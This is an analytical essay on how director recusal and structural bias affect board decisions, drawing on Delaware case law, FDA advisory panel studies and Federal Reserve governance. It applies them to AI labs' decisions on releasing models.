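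In May, before Oracle made its first offer, the committee approved written rules of recusal. Ellison could discuss the deal only with the committee. Any employee who worked on it had to know that he had stepped aside, and Oracle's managers could not join the negotiations unless the committee told them to. People took the rules seriously. NetSuite's co-founder, Evan Goldberg, hadn't received an invitation to Ellison's cherry blossom party and worried that Ellison was angry with him. Catz explained that Ellison wasn't allowed to contact him.

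The rules came more than four months after Ellison first left the room, and he made one mistake before then. When Goldberg phoned him in January, Ellison described how Oracle would run NetSuite after a purchase and reassured him that NetSuite's managers would stay. Ellison never told Oracle's board or the committee about the call. In *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, the trial judge, Glasscock (2023), declined to call this best practice but found that it gave Ellison no control over the committee.

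Glasscock was persuaded mainly by how the committee bargained. It first offered $100 a share, then $106. When NetSuite asked for $120, the committee refused to make another offer and was ready to abandon the deal. It finally agreed to $109, a dollar below its private ceiling, and later refused to raise the price when a large NetSuite stockholder held out for $133. All of this went against Ellison's financial interest. Catz attended many of the meetings, and the plaintiffs saw her as his agent, but she too pressed for a low price, and the committee made its decisions after she left.

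Glasscock therefore applied the business judgment rule. He thought Ellison could probably have swayed the board, but found that he had not tried. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (January 2025), holding that the potential to control a deal is not the same as controlling it. The plaintiffs had also complained that Ellison kept his plans for NetSuite from the committee. The justices were skeptical, because the plaintiffs would probably have accused him of meddling if he had shared his views. Even so, directors who step aside must still tell the board about material facts.

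### What the fuller recusal bought

Because Ellison recused himself and the committee was independent, the court never had to decide whether $109 was fair. Musk only partly recused himself, so he had to defend the price of SolarCity at an eleven-day trial. He could defend it only because the evidence on price was good, and a worse deal reached through the same process might have cost him billions.

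The advantage had limits. Ellison also went through a ten-day trial, because the plaintiffs' allegations were strong enough to survive his motion to dismiss. The litigation lasted from 2017 to 2025. Glasscock found that Ellison didn't control Oracle, so he didn't decide whether the same precautions would have been enough for someone who did.

The 2025 amendments make the contrast between the two cases less important. Under the definition summarized by Mondaq, a stockholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the power to elect most of the board is a controller only if they hold at least a third of the voting power and have managerial authority. Musk and Ellison each owned less than a third, so plaintiffs today would struggle to show that either man was a controller. Tesla might also qualify for the safe harbor even without a better recusal, because it had made the deal depend on a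 vote of its disinterested stockholders. That would depend on whether those stockholders knew enough. Slights thought that Tesla's failure to tell them about Musk's daily calls with the bankers "may well have been material".

Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies that approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors is now usually enough, even for a true controller. A company thus has less legal reason than in 2016 to keep an interested person out of the conversation. A careful lawyer would still recommend doing so, since private lobbying could cast doubt on whether the other directors were disinterested or properly informed.

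### When owning shares is not a conflict

The most common financial stake in a lab's safety decisions may not count as a conflict at all. According to Klehr, a director has an interest in a deal if she stands on both sides of it or would benefit in a way that the company or its stockholders generally do not. A profitable release raises the value of everyone's shares. A director who owns $50 million of stock gains more than a small investor does, but in the same way, so section 144 does not cover her vote.

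Section 365(c), the PBC provision on directors' stock mentioned earlier, applies the same reasoning when directors balance returns against public benefit. Owning stock does not "alone" create a conflict. Suppose staff ask for three more months of testing, and the delay would cut the share price by 4%. The director with $50 million of stock would lose $2 million on paper, but she would still be legally disinterested if she voted against the delay.

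If a director has no conflict, her vote faces only the lenient test described earlier for balancing decisions. Section 365(c) also protects her if she fails to strike the balance properly. Unless the company's certificate provides otherwise, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of personal liability and reimbursement of legal costs. In practice, she is unlikely to pay anything herself.

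The provision is defensible because without it a PBC that paid its directors in stock might have nobody left who could decide. The word "alone" also leaves some room for a challenge, for example if a stockholder could show that a director needed cash urgently and planned to sell shares right after the launch. A bonus that one director receives only if the model ships by June would still be a conflict, as it would at a conventional company.

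The law treats a director as neutral even though her shares give her a reason to favor stockholders over the other interests she must balance. OpenAI's 2019 rule, by contrast, barred a director from voting because of a stake that Delaware law would generally have treated as harmless at a company. That rule applied to the board of a nonprofit, which had no stockholders whose interests a director's shares could lead her to favor.

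OpenAI's current certificate requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, so those decisions arguably involve no balancing of interests, and section 365(c) may not apply to them. This probably changes little, because the ordinary rule would still not treat a gain shared by all stockholders as a conflict, and the director could keep her vote.

### The nonprofit side

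Charity law is stricter about insiders' money but focuses on much the same kind of event, self-dealing, which usually means a transaction between a charity and one of its own insiders, such as a director who sells it a building. Federal tax law lets most charities make such deals at a fair price and taxes an insider who receives more than fair value. It bans most of these deals for private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, even when the price is fair.

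The US Internal Revenue Service publishes a sample conflict-of-interest policy for charities. Under it, a director discloses a financial interest and leaves while the others decide whether it amounts to a conflict. If it does, the director may make a presentation but must then leave for the discussion and the vote. The remaining directors consider whether the charity could get a better deal elsewhere. Charities don't have to adopt the policy, but it specifies who decides whether a conflict exists, which OpenAI's 2019 rule did not.

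Neither self-dealing law nor the sample policy fits a model release well. If a Foundation director owns shares in OpenAI's company and the SSC approves a launch, the charity has not bought anything from her or sold her anything. Her shares may rise in value, but there is no contract to compare with a better offer. General duties of loyalty still apply, but they are harder to enforce without such a comparison.

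Few people could bring a case over a director's recusal. The state attorney general can sue over the misuse of a charity, and some states also let a fellow director do so. Members of the public usually can't, even those the charity exists to help. At the PBC, only stockholders above the ownership threshold can enforce the balancing duty. Someone harmed by a model might have an ordinary injury claim against the company, but that claim would be about the harm, not about which directors should have voted.

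### From a fair price to a safe release

Courts can test a price because they have many other figures to compare it with. In the SolarCity case, the final price fell within or below each of the seven price ranges Evercore had given Tesla's board. The NetSuite plaintiffs could quantify their complaint. They argued that with better information the committee would have paid close to $74.58 a share instead of $109. Experts disagree about such figures, but they are estimating the same quantity, and a court can order someone to pay the difference.

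A judge reviewing a release would have test results, the lab's own risk thresholds and perhaps the opinions of outside experts. This evidence could expose a reckless decision, such as releasing a model that had failed a test the lab called essential. It would help much less where competent people disagreed about whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misuse justified three months' delay. That risk has no market price, and a harmless release wouldn't prove the decision was sound, because the lab may just have been lucky.

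The law's tests of process transfer better to safety decisions. A court could ask whether a safety committee had its own advisers, considered alternatives, questioned managers' assumptions and was willing to say no, as Glasscock asked about Oracle's committee. It could also look for decisions that went against the interest of the person who stepped aside. For example, delaying a valuable product for two months over the chief executive's objections would be evidence of independence comparable to Oracle's refusal to raise its offer.

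But a court would then have to judge a safety decision almost entirely by its process. Tesla's deal survived a flawed process because the court found the price fair. If Musk had played the same role in a decision to release a dangerous model, the judge would have had no equally solid second test to apply. A safety decision therefore needs a cleaner recusal than a purchase does, but directors have less legal reason to recuse themselves because such a decision often involves no conflict of interest under the law.

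Timing makes this worse. A court can sometimes block a deal before it closes, but a stockholder would have to learn of a planned release, and of the directors' interests in it, in time to ask a court to stop it. After the release, a court can award money to the company or its stockholders, but it can't retrieve a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already public. And if the chief executive approved the launch without a board vote, there may be no directors' decision for section 144 to protect or a stockholder to challenge.

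## How much does removing a conflicted vote change the outcome?

Removing a conflicted vote changes a decision only when the remaining voters are closely divided. Studies of public panels have found that few votes were that close, though the best-studied panels had already excluded the people with the largest stakes.

### An illustration with seven directors

The numbers in this example are invented. Seven directors vote on whether to delay a release. Two have stakes in the company and always vote to release. The other five have no stake, and each votes to delay with probability 0.6, independently of the others.

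If all seven vote, a delay needs four votes, which must all come from the five directors without stakes. The chance that exactly four of them want a delay is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 25.9%. The chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The delay therefore passes 34% of the time.

If the two directors with stakes recuse themselves, a delay needs only three of the remaining five votes. It now also passes when exactly three of the five want it, which has a probability of 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. This raises its total chance of passing to 68%. Recusal doesn't change the outcome of any other split, because four or more directors would already have enough votes to pass the delay, and two or fewer still wouldn't.

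Now suppose that managers filter what the board sees, and a one-sided briefing lowers each unconflicted director's probability of voting to delay from 0.6 to 0.4. With the two conflicted directors recused, the chances of three, four and five votes for delay are 23.0%, 7.7% and 1.0%, so the delay passes 32% of the time. This is slightly less often than when the board was well informed and both conflicted directors voted, so the filtering cancels the gain from recusal. Recusal still helps the misled board, which would delay only 9% of the time without it.

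The example assumes that directors vote independently, but real directors read the same reports and listen to each other. If the five always voted as a block, the delay would pass 60% of the time with or without recusal. The example also ignores what the two conflicted directors say before the vote, which could mislead or inform their colleagues. Finally, it assumes that recusal lowers the number of votes needed. If the company's rules required a majority of all seven seats, a delay would still need four votes, and recusal would not change the outcome.

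Nor does the example assume that a delay is the right decision. Recusal makes a delay likelier whether or not the model is dangerous.

### Recounting the votes on FDA panels

The best data come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on whether drugs are safe and effective. Members disclose their ties to drug companies, and transcripts show how they voted, so researchers can recount the votes without the conflicted members.

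*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covered all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Only 76 included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and the researchers took one vote from each. Removing everyone with a tie to the drug's maker or to a competitor did not change the outcome at any meeting, though it made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favorable at eight.

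Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, so he had no obvious reason to want such a weak result. FDA supporters took the result as proof that the agency's rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Lurie answered that nobody would tolerate biased jurors just because the verdict would have been the same without them. He has a point, since an agency can't know in advance which votes will be close.

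Thirty-four of the 76 votes were unanimous, so removing conflicted voters could not have reversed them. The panels were also larger than most company boards, as a typical meeting had nine committee members and four voting consultants. On a board of seven, a three-vote change in the margin would eliminate a 5–2 majority, although a smaller board would probably have fewer conflicted voters to remove.

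Recusal would have changed the outcome in 2005, just after the study period, when a panel considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Voters who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for voters without conflicts. Without the conflicted voters, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. So recusal may change few decisions, but they are likely to be the contested ones, where the evidence is mixed and a safety board is most needed.

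The recount removes the conflicted members' votes but not the influence of what they said in the discussion. If they swayed their colleagues, the remaining votes would be biased too. To test for this, Lurie and colleagues checked whether panels with more conflicted members favored drugs more often. They found no such pattern, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

### Which ties go with biased votes

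In the same study, voters with any tie were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to favor the drug. The link was clearest for ties to a competitor. Ties to the drug's own maker showed no significant effect, but the researchers had only 11 usable meetings for that comparison. They suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a friendly attitude toward the industry. If so, money is only part of the problem. A director may have bought shares in an AI lab because she already believed in releasing models quickly, and selling the shares wouldn't change that belief.

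In 2009 ERG, a research contractor for the FDA, extended the analysis to panels on medical devices and biological products. It found no statistically significant link between panelists' financial ties and their votes, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

A much larger study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), did find a link. It analyzed 15,739 votes from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. For members with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor, the odds of voting in the sponsor's favor were 1.49 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant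 bias.

If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, these ratios would raise that chance to about 60% and 83%. The researcher gave similar figures at a later conference, covered in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask*. She put the overall effect at about 10 percentage points, but said an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the chance from 50% to 85%.

The table applies her odds ratios to the seven-director example, replacing the assumption that directors with stakes always vote to release.

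| How the two directors with stakes vote | Delay passes if they vote | Delay passes if they are recused |
|---|---|---|
| Always to release | 34% | 68% |
| With the bias of sponsor-only advisory board members | 49% | 68% |
| With the average bias of members tied only to the sponsor | 65% | 68% |
| Exactly like the other five | 71% | 68% |

Recusal raises the chance of a delay by three percentage points with the average bias, and by 19 with the strongest bias that Pham-Kanter reported. If the two directors have no bias, recusal slightly lowers the chance of a delay, because a smaller group's majority vote is less likely to match the way its members lean. The drop could be larger if the two knew more than their colleagues. The directors are hypothetical, and the bias estimates come from votes on drugs, not AI models, but the value of recusal clearly depends on how biased the recused directors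 are.

A director who owns shares in one lab resembles the members tied only to the drug's sponsor. An investor with stakes in several rival labs looks more like the members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors, and might care less about which lab ships first. But that investor could still profit if the whole industry moved faster, an incentive with no close parallel in a vote on a single drug.

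Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, examined more than 5,700 votes on 416 drug evaluations and found almost no evidence that conflicts of interest bias votes. When the FDA went on to approve a drug, conflicted members were about 40% less likely than others to have disagreed. They warn that excluding such members could make the panels worse. However, the FDA considers its panels' votes when it decides, so agreement with the FDA is not an independent test of who was right. The report came from an institute whose board of overseers included a Pfizer lawyer, which is a reason to read it carefully but not to dismiss it.

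Recusal can deprive a board of expertise it needs, whatever the size of the bias. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. A lab would have the same problem if it excluded its only director with a technical background from a vote on a dangerous model.

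In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence linking members' financial ties to their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. These speakers had no votes, so a rule about voting would not have applied to them.

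### The stakes the studies could not include

The largest conflicts are missing from this research because the FDA screens people before they vote. In the period Lurie and colleagues studied, the agency automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company the meeting was likely to affect. Greg Brockman's reported stake in OpenAI, nearly $30 billion, is roughly 300,000 times that limit. Bias may not grow in proportion to money, but a study of professors with modest shareholdings is poor evidence that a billionaire would be impartial.

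Screening also makes recusal hard to study. The FDA generally keeps recused members out of the meeting, so nobody learns how they would have voted. Researchers can only remove the votes of members the FDA cleared to take part, so they probably underestimate the effect of screening.

Formal recusals are also uncommon. In the 2001–2004 study, only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal, although 28% of appearances by members and voting consultants involved a disclosed conflict. One recused member, who had invented a competing product, lost his seat for the meeting and then spoke at its public hearing.

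The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a more recent count in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). From June 2018 to May 2025, there were 15 recusals among 496 invitations to meetings of the FDA committees that review opioids. The FDA also allowed one member with a financial conflict to take part, because it wanted the member's expertise and considered the shareholding small. Outsiders can't judge whether 15 was too few, because the FDA withdrew its guidance on identifying financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. They also can't judge whether OpenAI's directors recuse themselves often enough, because OpenAI's conflict policy is unpublished.

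### When conflicted experts voted anyway

A recusal rule can also fail because people ignore it. In the ninth edition of its guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians tried to stop experts from voting on recommendations where they had a conflict, though they could still help prepare and interpret the evidence. The rule covered intellectual conflicts as well as financial ones, so researchers' own published work could disqualify them. At the final conference, in February 2011, the organizers told participants forcefully and repeatedly not to vote where they had a conflict, but voting was anonymous.

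In *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy*, Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013) surveyed the participants and compared the votes with their declared conflicts. Only nine of the 628 recommendations had gone to a vote. On one, all 14 conflicted panelists followed the rule. On seven others, compliance ranged from one panelist in 19 to one in three.

The researchers then assumed the worst case, in which every forbidden vote had gone to the winning side. On that assumption, the breaches could have affected two recommendations. One was about whether orthopedic surgery patients should get heparin, a drug that prevents clots, or aspirin combined with a compression device. Nobody knows whether the breaches changed either recommendation, because the ballots were secret.

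Directors are less likely to cast a forbidden vote because a company board is small, its members know who has stepped aside, and the minutes can record each vote. But full recusal also rules out private conversations with colleagues and staff. Nobody counts those conversations, so the anonymous ballot may better indicate how well directors follow that part of the rule.

At the same time, the college put specialists in research methods, instead of experts on blood clots, in charge of each chapter. *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology* (Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) compared two editions of the guidelines and concluded that the handling of conflicts and the methodology heavily affected how strong the recommendations were. The comparison doesn't show that the voting ban caused this effect, and most conflicted panelists ignored the ban on most of the contested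 questions. Putting different people in charge of the evidence may well have mattered more. A lab could do the same by having people who don't answer to the chief executive write the safety reports.

### City councils and planning boards

City councils are closer to company boards in size, but there are few recusals to study. PubliCola's *The Most Common Reason for Past City Council Recusals* (2025) found about nine recusals over financial conflicts in Seattle's records between 2001 and 2025. The low number could mean that few members had conflicts or that few admitted to them.

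The evidence is better on what members with an industry background do when they take part. Ouasbaa, Solé-Ollé and Viladecans-Marsal studied California city councils from 1995 to 2019. They used close elections, in which chance largely decides whether a property developer wins. Electing a developer led to a 68% increase in the number of housing units the council approved during the developer's term. The developers were especially effective at winning approvals where the council had discretion over zoning.

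A new member has only one vote, so an effect this large suggests either that many votes were close or that the developer also persuaded colleagues. The study doesn't show what recusal would have done, or that the developers were serving themselves. Many of them presumably believed in building more homes, and the researchers found no sign that voters punished them for it. A recusal rule aimed at particular projects would leave that general outlook in place. Similarly, such a rule at a lab would leave in place the general outlook of directors who mostly come from the technology industry.

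### Keeping bankers away from bank supervision

Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 regional Reserve Banks has nine directors, three of whom represent commercial banks that the Reserve Bank may supervise. By long-standing practice, directors do not vote on the supervision of any particular bank. This is a permanent form of recusal, which goes further than asking directors to leave the room. A similar separation was tested during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the Reserve Banks lent more than a trillion dollars in emergency loans.

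GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011) identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that borrowed from the emergency programs. GAO reviewed the boards' minutes, interviewed directors and officials, and found no evidence that the boards had helped design the programs or approve borrowers. It also found no systematic favoritism toward particular institutions. This is the best evidence here that separating conflicted people from a decision can work, but the conditions were unusual because a separate public body, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, authorized most of the programs and published the criteria for borrowing. A lab's board has no such body above it to take over a release decision.

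Even so, some directors gave advice before the programs existed. Staff at the New York Reserve Bank asked large financial firms and other companies how to design the programs, including companies whose chief executives sat on the bank's board. One of these was General Electric, a major issuer of the short-term debt that one program was meant to support. Officials told GAO that the executives had spoken as market participants and had not approved or recommended anything as directors. Separating those roles may satisfy the conflict-of-interest law, but the executives could still have influenced the design. A lab director whose company buys the lab's models could likewise advise the lab as a customer without voting.

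Investors seem to value these seats. In ProMarket's *A Directorship at a Federal Reserve Bank Is Good News for Banks* (2023), the economist Renée Adams reports that a bank's share price rose by about 1% more than expected when one of its executives won a Reserve Bank seat. For directors who weren't bankers, their companies' share prices fell by about 0.6%. Adams also found signs that banks with a seat got better information and, more tentatively, gentler supervision. Her stock-market results can't show which benefit investors had in mind, and some investors may have taken the election as a sign that the bank was doing well. But the results fit the idea that a board seat is worth having even without a vote on the matters that affect the holder most.

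The Reserve Banks also struggled to keep track of conflicts. The chairman of the New York Reserve Bank was a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs, so he became ineligible for his seat when Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008. The Reserve Bank asked for a waiver without consulting its full board. While he waited, the chairman acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan that the Reserve Bank didn't know about. He got the waiver in January 2009 and resigned in May. Directors did not have to disclose their financial holdings, because officials didn't want to burden people performing a civic duty.

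Recusal looked even weaker when a director's own firm was failing. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers was on the New York Fed's board as Lehman collapsed in 2008. Reserve Bank officials concluded that keeping him out of meetings might not deal with the appearance of a conflict, but that a public resignation might alarm the markets and speed up the collapse. He eventually resigned before Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

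The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco faced much the same choice in 2022. American Banker's *SF Fed wanted to boot SVB's Becker from board before failure* reports that the Reserve Bank considered removing the head of Silicon Valley Bank from its board but kept him, partly for fear of sending a signal to the markets. Silicon Valley Bank failed the next year. A lab would face similar pressure if a prominent director's conflict became serious just before a share sale, because a sudden departure could itself worry investors.

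After the 2008 crisis, Congress moved the restriction to an earlier stage by barring the directors who represent banks from helping to appoint a Reserve Bank's president, who oversees bank supervision. Several Reserve Banks also stopped them from voting on the appointment of senior supervisors. The equivalent at a lab would be to bar directors with stakes from hiring, paying or firing the chief executive, who usually makes the release decision.

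## Can a recused director still sway those who vote?

A recused director can still affect a vote through informal influence and structural bias. Informal influence comes from what he tells colleagues before he leaves and what they expect from him when he returns. Structural bias means his colleagues may favor him without any effort on his part, because he helped choose them or because they have worked together for years. A strict ban on contact could stop much of his lobbying but would not remove his colleagues' loyalty.

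Studies of expert panels and company boards support both mechanisms. The effects are mostly modest, and almost none of the studies involved an actual recusal.

### How influence outlasts the vote

Suppose a lab's chief executive wants to release a model in June and must step aside when the board votes on more testing. During the spring he mentions the June launch to several directors, so any later date looks like a delay. At the meeting he gives his opinion and then leaves, as some forms of recusal allow, so the others discuss the question knowing what he wants. Afterward he reads the minutes, or a friend tells him who voted which way, and his colleagues still need his cooperation on other matters.

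The recused director persuades his colleagues in the spring and at the meeting. After that, they may also worry about how he will react. Written rules like those Oracle adopted for the NetSuite purchase can stop him from lobbying them, but everyone still knows he will return.

The chief executive may be right, so persuasion isn't always harmful, but directors may give his opinion more weight than it deserves. Suppose a director has read the test results and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is safe enough to release. The chief executive then tells her it is safe. If he judged both safe and unsafe models correctly 80% of the time, she should raise her estimate to 50%. But suppose he wants the launch so much that he would call 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe models safe. His opinion is then weak evidence, and her estimate should rise only to about 23%. If she forgets to allow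 for his interest, she will put the chance at 50% when she should still think the model is probably unsafe. These numbers are invented, but the same mistake is possible whenever someone with a stake in the decision speaks before leaving.

### What changed when FDA panels stopped voting in turn

The FDA's advisory committees offer a partial test of how much experts follow each other. Until July 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and the FDA worried that early votes swayed later voters. Since then, members have all voted at once, first by raising their hands and later electronically, and explained their votes afterward.

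If members had been following each other's votes, unanimous votes should have become rarer after the change. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) examined 13 meetings from the two and a half years before the change. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) and a newer study, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, compared votes before and after it.

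| Study | Sample | Unanimous when members voted in turn | Unanimous when members voted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 38 questions, 2005–2007 | 45% | Not counted |
| Newham and Midjord | 813 questions, 1996–2014 | 48% | 29% |
| *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 563 meetings, 1999–2016 | About 45% | 26% |

The large drop doesn't prove that members had been copying each other, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate copying from real agreement. In the model, each member forms a private view of the drug that is right about 80% of the time, and some members also take account of the votes they have heard. Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members did this, and that about 9% of the votes cast in turn were "herd votes", where the member would have voted the other way without hearing her colleagues. If the same rate applied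 to a board with five voting directors, about one vote would change in every two decisions. As with a conflicted vote, that would alter the result only when the board was closely divided.

Temporary panel members were more easily swayed than regular ones. The model's estimated share who paid attention to earlier votes is 55% for temporary members and 38% for regular members. A new outside director at an AI lab might be similarly open to influence, especially if the subject is unfamiliar. But nobody can directly observe whether a member voted by following others, so all these estimates depend on the model being roughly right.

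*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* puts more weight on the discussion before the vote. A member who must vote without knowing how her colleagues voted has more reason to question them beforehand. After 2007, discussions covered a wider range of topics, members directed more of their questions to each other, and speaking time was more equal. When the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the direct effect of the voting method fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

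The recommendations also seem to have improved. Under the new method, a smaller share of recommended drugs later received a boxed warning (a prominent notice of serious risks) or left the market over safety or effectiveness. This measure doesn't count good drugs that the panels wrongly rejected, although the share of drugs they recommended rose slightly.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the FDA changed several things at about the same time. The new voting method stopped members from attaching comments and conditions to their votes, as they could when they voted aloud. A later chapter, *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015), argues that people have underestimated the effect of ending spoken votes. The FDA also made it harder for experts with conflicts of interest to get permission to take part, so the panels' membership may have changed.

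A changed vote is not always a sign of weakness. In 2005, one member switched his vote from no to yes on adding a warning to the label of the drug formoterol. He had voted no because of a particular reservation, then heard that his colleagues shared it. Urfalino and Costa use the case to show how spoken voting could reopen the debate. His colleagues had influenced him, but he had also learned something relevant about what they meant.

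Voting simultaneously doesn't remove the influence of the discussion either. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. If late speakers had simply copied earlier ones, they would have tended to join the majority, so a likelier explanation is that early speakers set the terms of the debate. The study covered only one panel, and the result for simultaneous votes was barely statistically significant. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about recusal that lets the interested director speak first and then leave.

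### The cost of crossing a colleague

Directors may also go along with an absent colleague to protect their own standing. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, studied how the American corporate elite resisted reforms that limited managers' freedom. Peers sometimes shunned directors who had taken part in changes that strengthened a board's control over management. A director who has seen this happen to a colleague may go along even if nobody threatens her.

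Recusal is a poor defense against the pressure of being shunned. The people doing the shunning may sit on other boards and have no part in the decision, so they have nothing to recuse themselves from.

The pressure may be weaker now than when Westphal and Khanna studied it. For most of the twentieth century, a small "inner circle" of directors with seats on several boards linked nearly every major American company. Chu and Davis (2016) found that companies became less keen on such directors in the 2000s and that the inner circle disappeared, so a director who annoys one group of executives today may have less to lose. But the AI industry is still small enough for the same founders and investors to keep meeting, and some of OpenAI's directors have had business interests elsewhere in it. It is unclear whether a vote to delay one product would cause as much resentment as a reform that weakened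 chief executives in general.

A recused director's influence depends heavily on who can see how the others voted. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Urfalino and Costa discuss, generally favored open voting because it makes voters answer to public opinion, but he made an exception where it would let particular interests put pressure on them. On company boards, the other directors often know how each person voted, and the chief executive can usually find out, but the public can't. A director who votes to halt a release therefore risks resentment from colleagues and the chief executive, without the public support that open voting might bring her.

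### Bias in the directors who stay

Even if the chief executive recuses himself fully and never learns how anyone voted, the remaining directors may still side with him. The legal scholars Cox and Munsinger raised this worry in 1985 in their structural bias argument.

The argument starts with how sitting directors and chief executives fill board seats. They tend to recruit people they know, or people whose views they find sensible. The new director then learns how the board works, which usually means trusting management on most questions. After a few years she thinks of her colleagues as able and decent, partly because she has approved so many of their decisions. When one of them is recused, she has to judge a proposal from someone whose judgment she has often endorsed. She may also remember that she could be the one recused next time. She gains nothing from the decision and may not feel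 she is doing anyone a favor.

Good evidence supports the first step. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) studied 2,083 large American companies between 2000 and 2007 and found that companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint outside directors who already had a connection to the chief executive. It also cites earlier work by Zajac and Westphal, who found that chief executives with more control over appointments tended to get directors who had been friendly to chief executives at other companies.

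There may be an innocent explanation, since a chief executive can easily find good candidates among their contacts. Inferring loyalty from appointment dates alone is also risky. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) focused on directors appointed after the chief executive took office, who are easy to identify without knowing anything about friendships. At a hybrid lab, however, someone else, such as Anthropic's trust, may have chosen those directors, and they may owe the chief executive nothing.

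Directors may be tied through a shared institution rather than a friendship or a business deal. A 2003 Delaware ruling in an earlier Oracle case concerned directors' ties through Stanford University. A professor asked to judge a donor to her university has no money at stake, but she may find it awkward to rule against him, and a lost donation could hurt her colleagues. A conflict policy that covers only shares and contracts would miss this.

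### Friends of the chief executive

The usual definition of an independent director considers only financial and family ties to the chief executive or the company, so it leaves out most friendships. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) found that 87% of boards were independent by this definition, but only 62% were when social ties also counted.

Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less than boards that passed only the conventional one. They also tied the chief executive's pay and job security more closely to performance.

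This is some of the most relevant evidence on recusal, because chief executives don't normally vote on their own pay or dismissal. If a friendly board still treats an absent chief executive more generously, keeping him out of the vote hasn't made the board neutral. But the study compares different companies, and an executive with many useful friends may simply be worth more to the company. Fracassi and Tate mention several other studies that linked overlapping board seats to higher executive pay, and older ones that found little sign of a link.

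Fracassi and Tate counted a director as connected to the chief executive if the two had worked at the same company before, currently served together at another one, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. Under the conventional definition of independence, having more independent directors made no significant difference to a company's market value. The difference became significant once they reclassified directors connected to the chief executive as insiders.

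That comparison could still mislead, because struggling companies may recruit different kinds of directors. So the researchers looked at what happened when an independent director died or retired, which is less likely to reflect the company's recent performance. The company's value, measured against its assets, rose by about 7% more when the departing director had a tie to the chief executive than when the director had none. This difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level in the main test, but reached the more usual 5% level when they used a shorter period. Retirements aren't random, since a director may choose when to go.

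Takeover bids by companies with many such ties cost the bidders' shareholders an average of $473 million, $354 million more than bids by other companies. An acquisition resembles a major model release in that the chief executive often proposes it and the directors must decide whether to block it.

However, friendly boards aren't always more adventurous. Lee's *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value* (2012) found that American companies with more ties between directors and the chief executive were less inclined to make acquisitions from 2000 to 2010. Fracassi and Tate had found the opposite in data that covered most of the same years. The two studies may have measured ties differently, but their disagreement is a good reason not to assume that a friendly board will favor speed. If structural bias makes directors favor what the chief executive wants, friendly directors would also support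 one who wanted to delay a release.

Independence rules seem to have done little to limit these friendships. American boards became formally more independent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with ties to the chief executive, or in how readily companies appointed them.

### Reputation and legal duty

The main reply to the structural bias argument is that directors have good reasons to resist such bias. They can be sued, and a director who helps a friend at the company's expense may lose other board seats and the respect of people outside the company. Directors sometimes stand up to powerful colleagues. Oracle's committee, for example, was ready to abandon the NetSuite purchase despite Ellison's interest in it.

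Fracassi and Tate's results give the reply some support. Companies gained value after a connected director left mainly where shareholders had weak rights. Where shareholders had strong rights, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that outside pressure can restrain a friendly board, although the difference between the two groups of companies was not itself statistically significant.

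If Westphal and Khanna are right, a director who curbs management may gain a good reputation with the public but a bad one with the executives who recommend people for boards. Zajac and Westphal's result suggests that at some companies a record of friendliness to management helps a director get another board seat.

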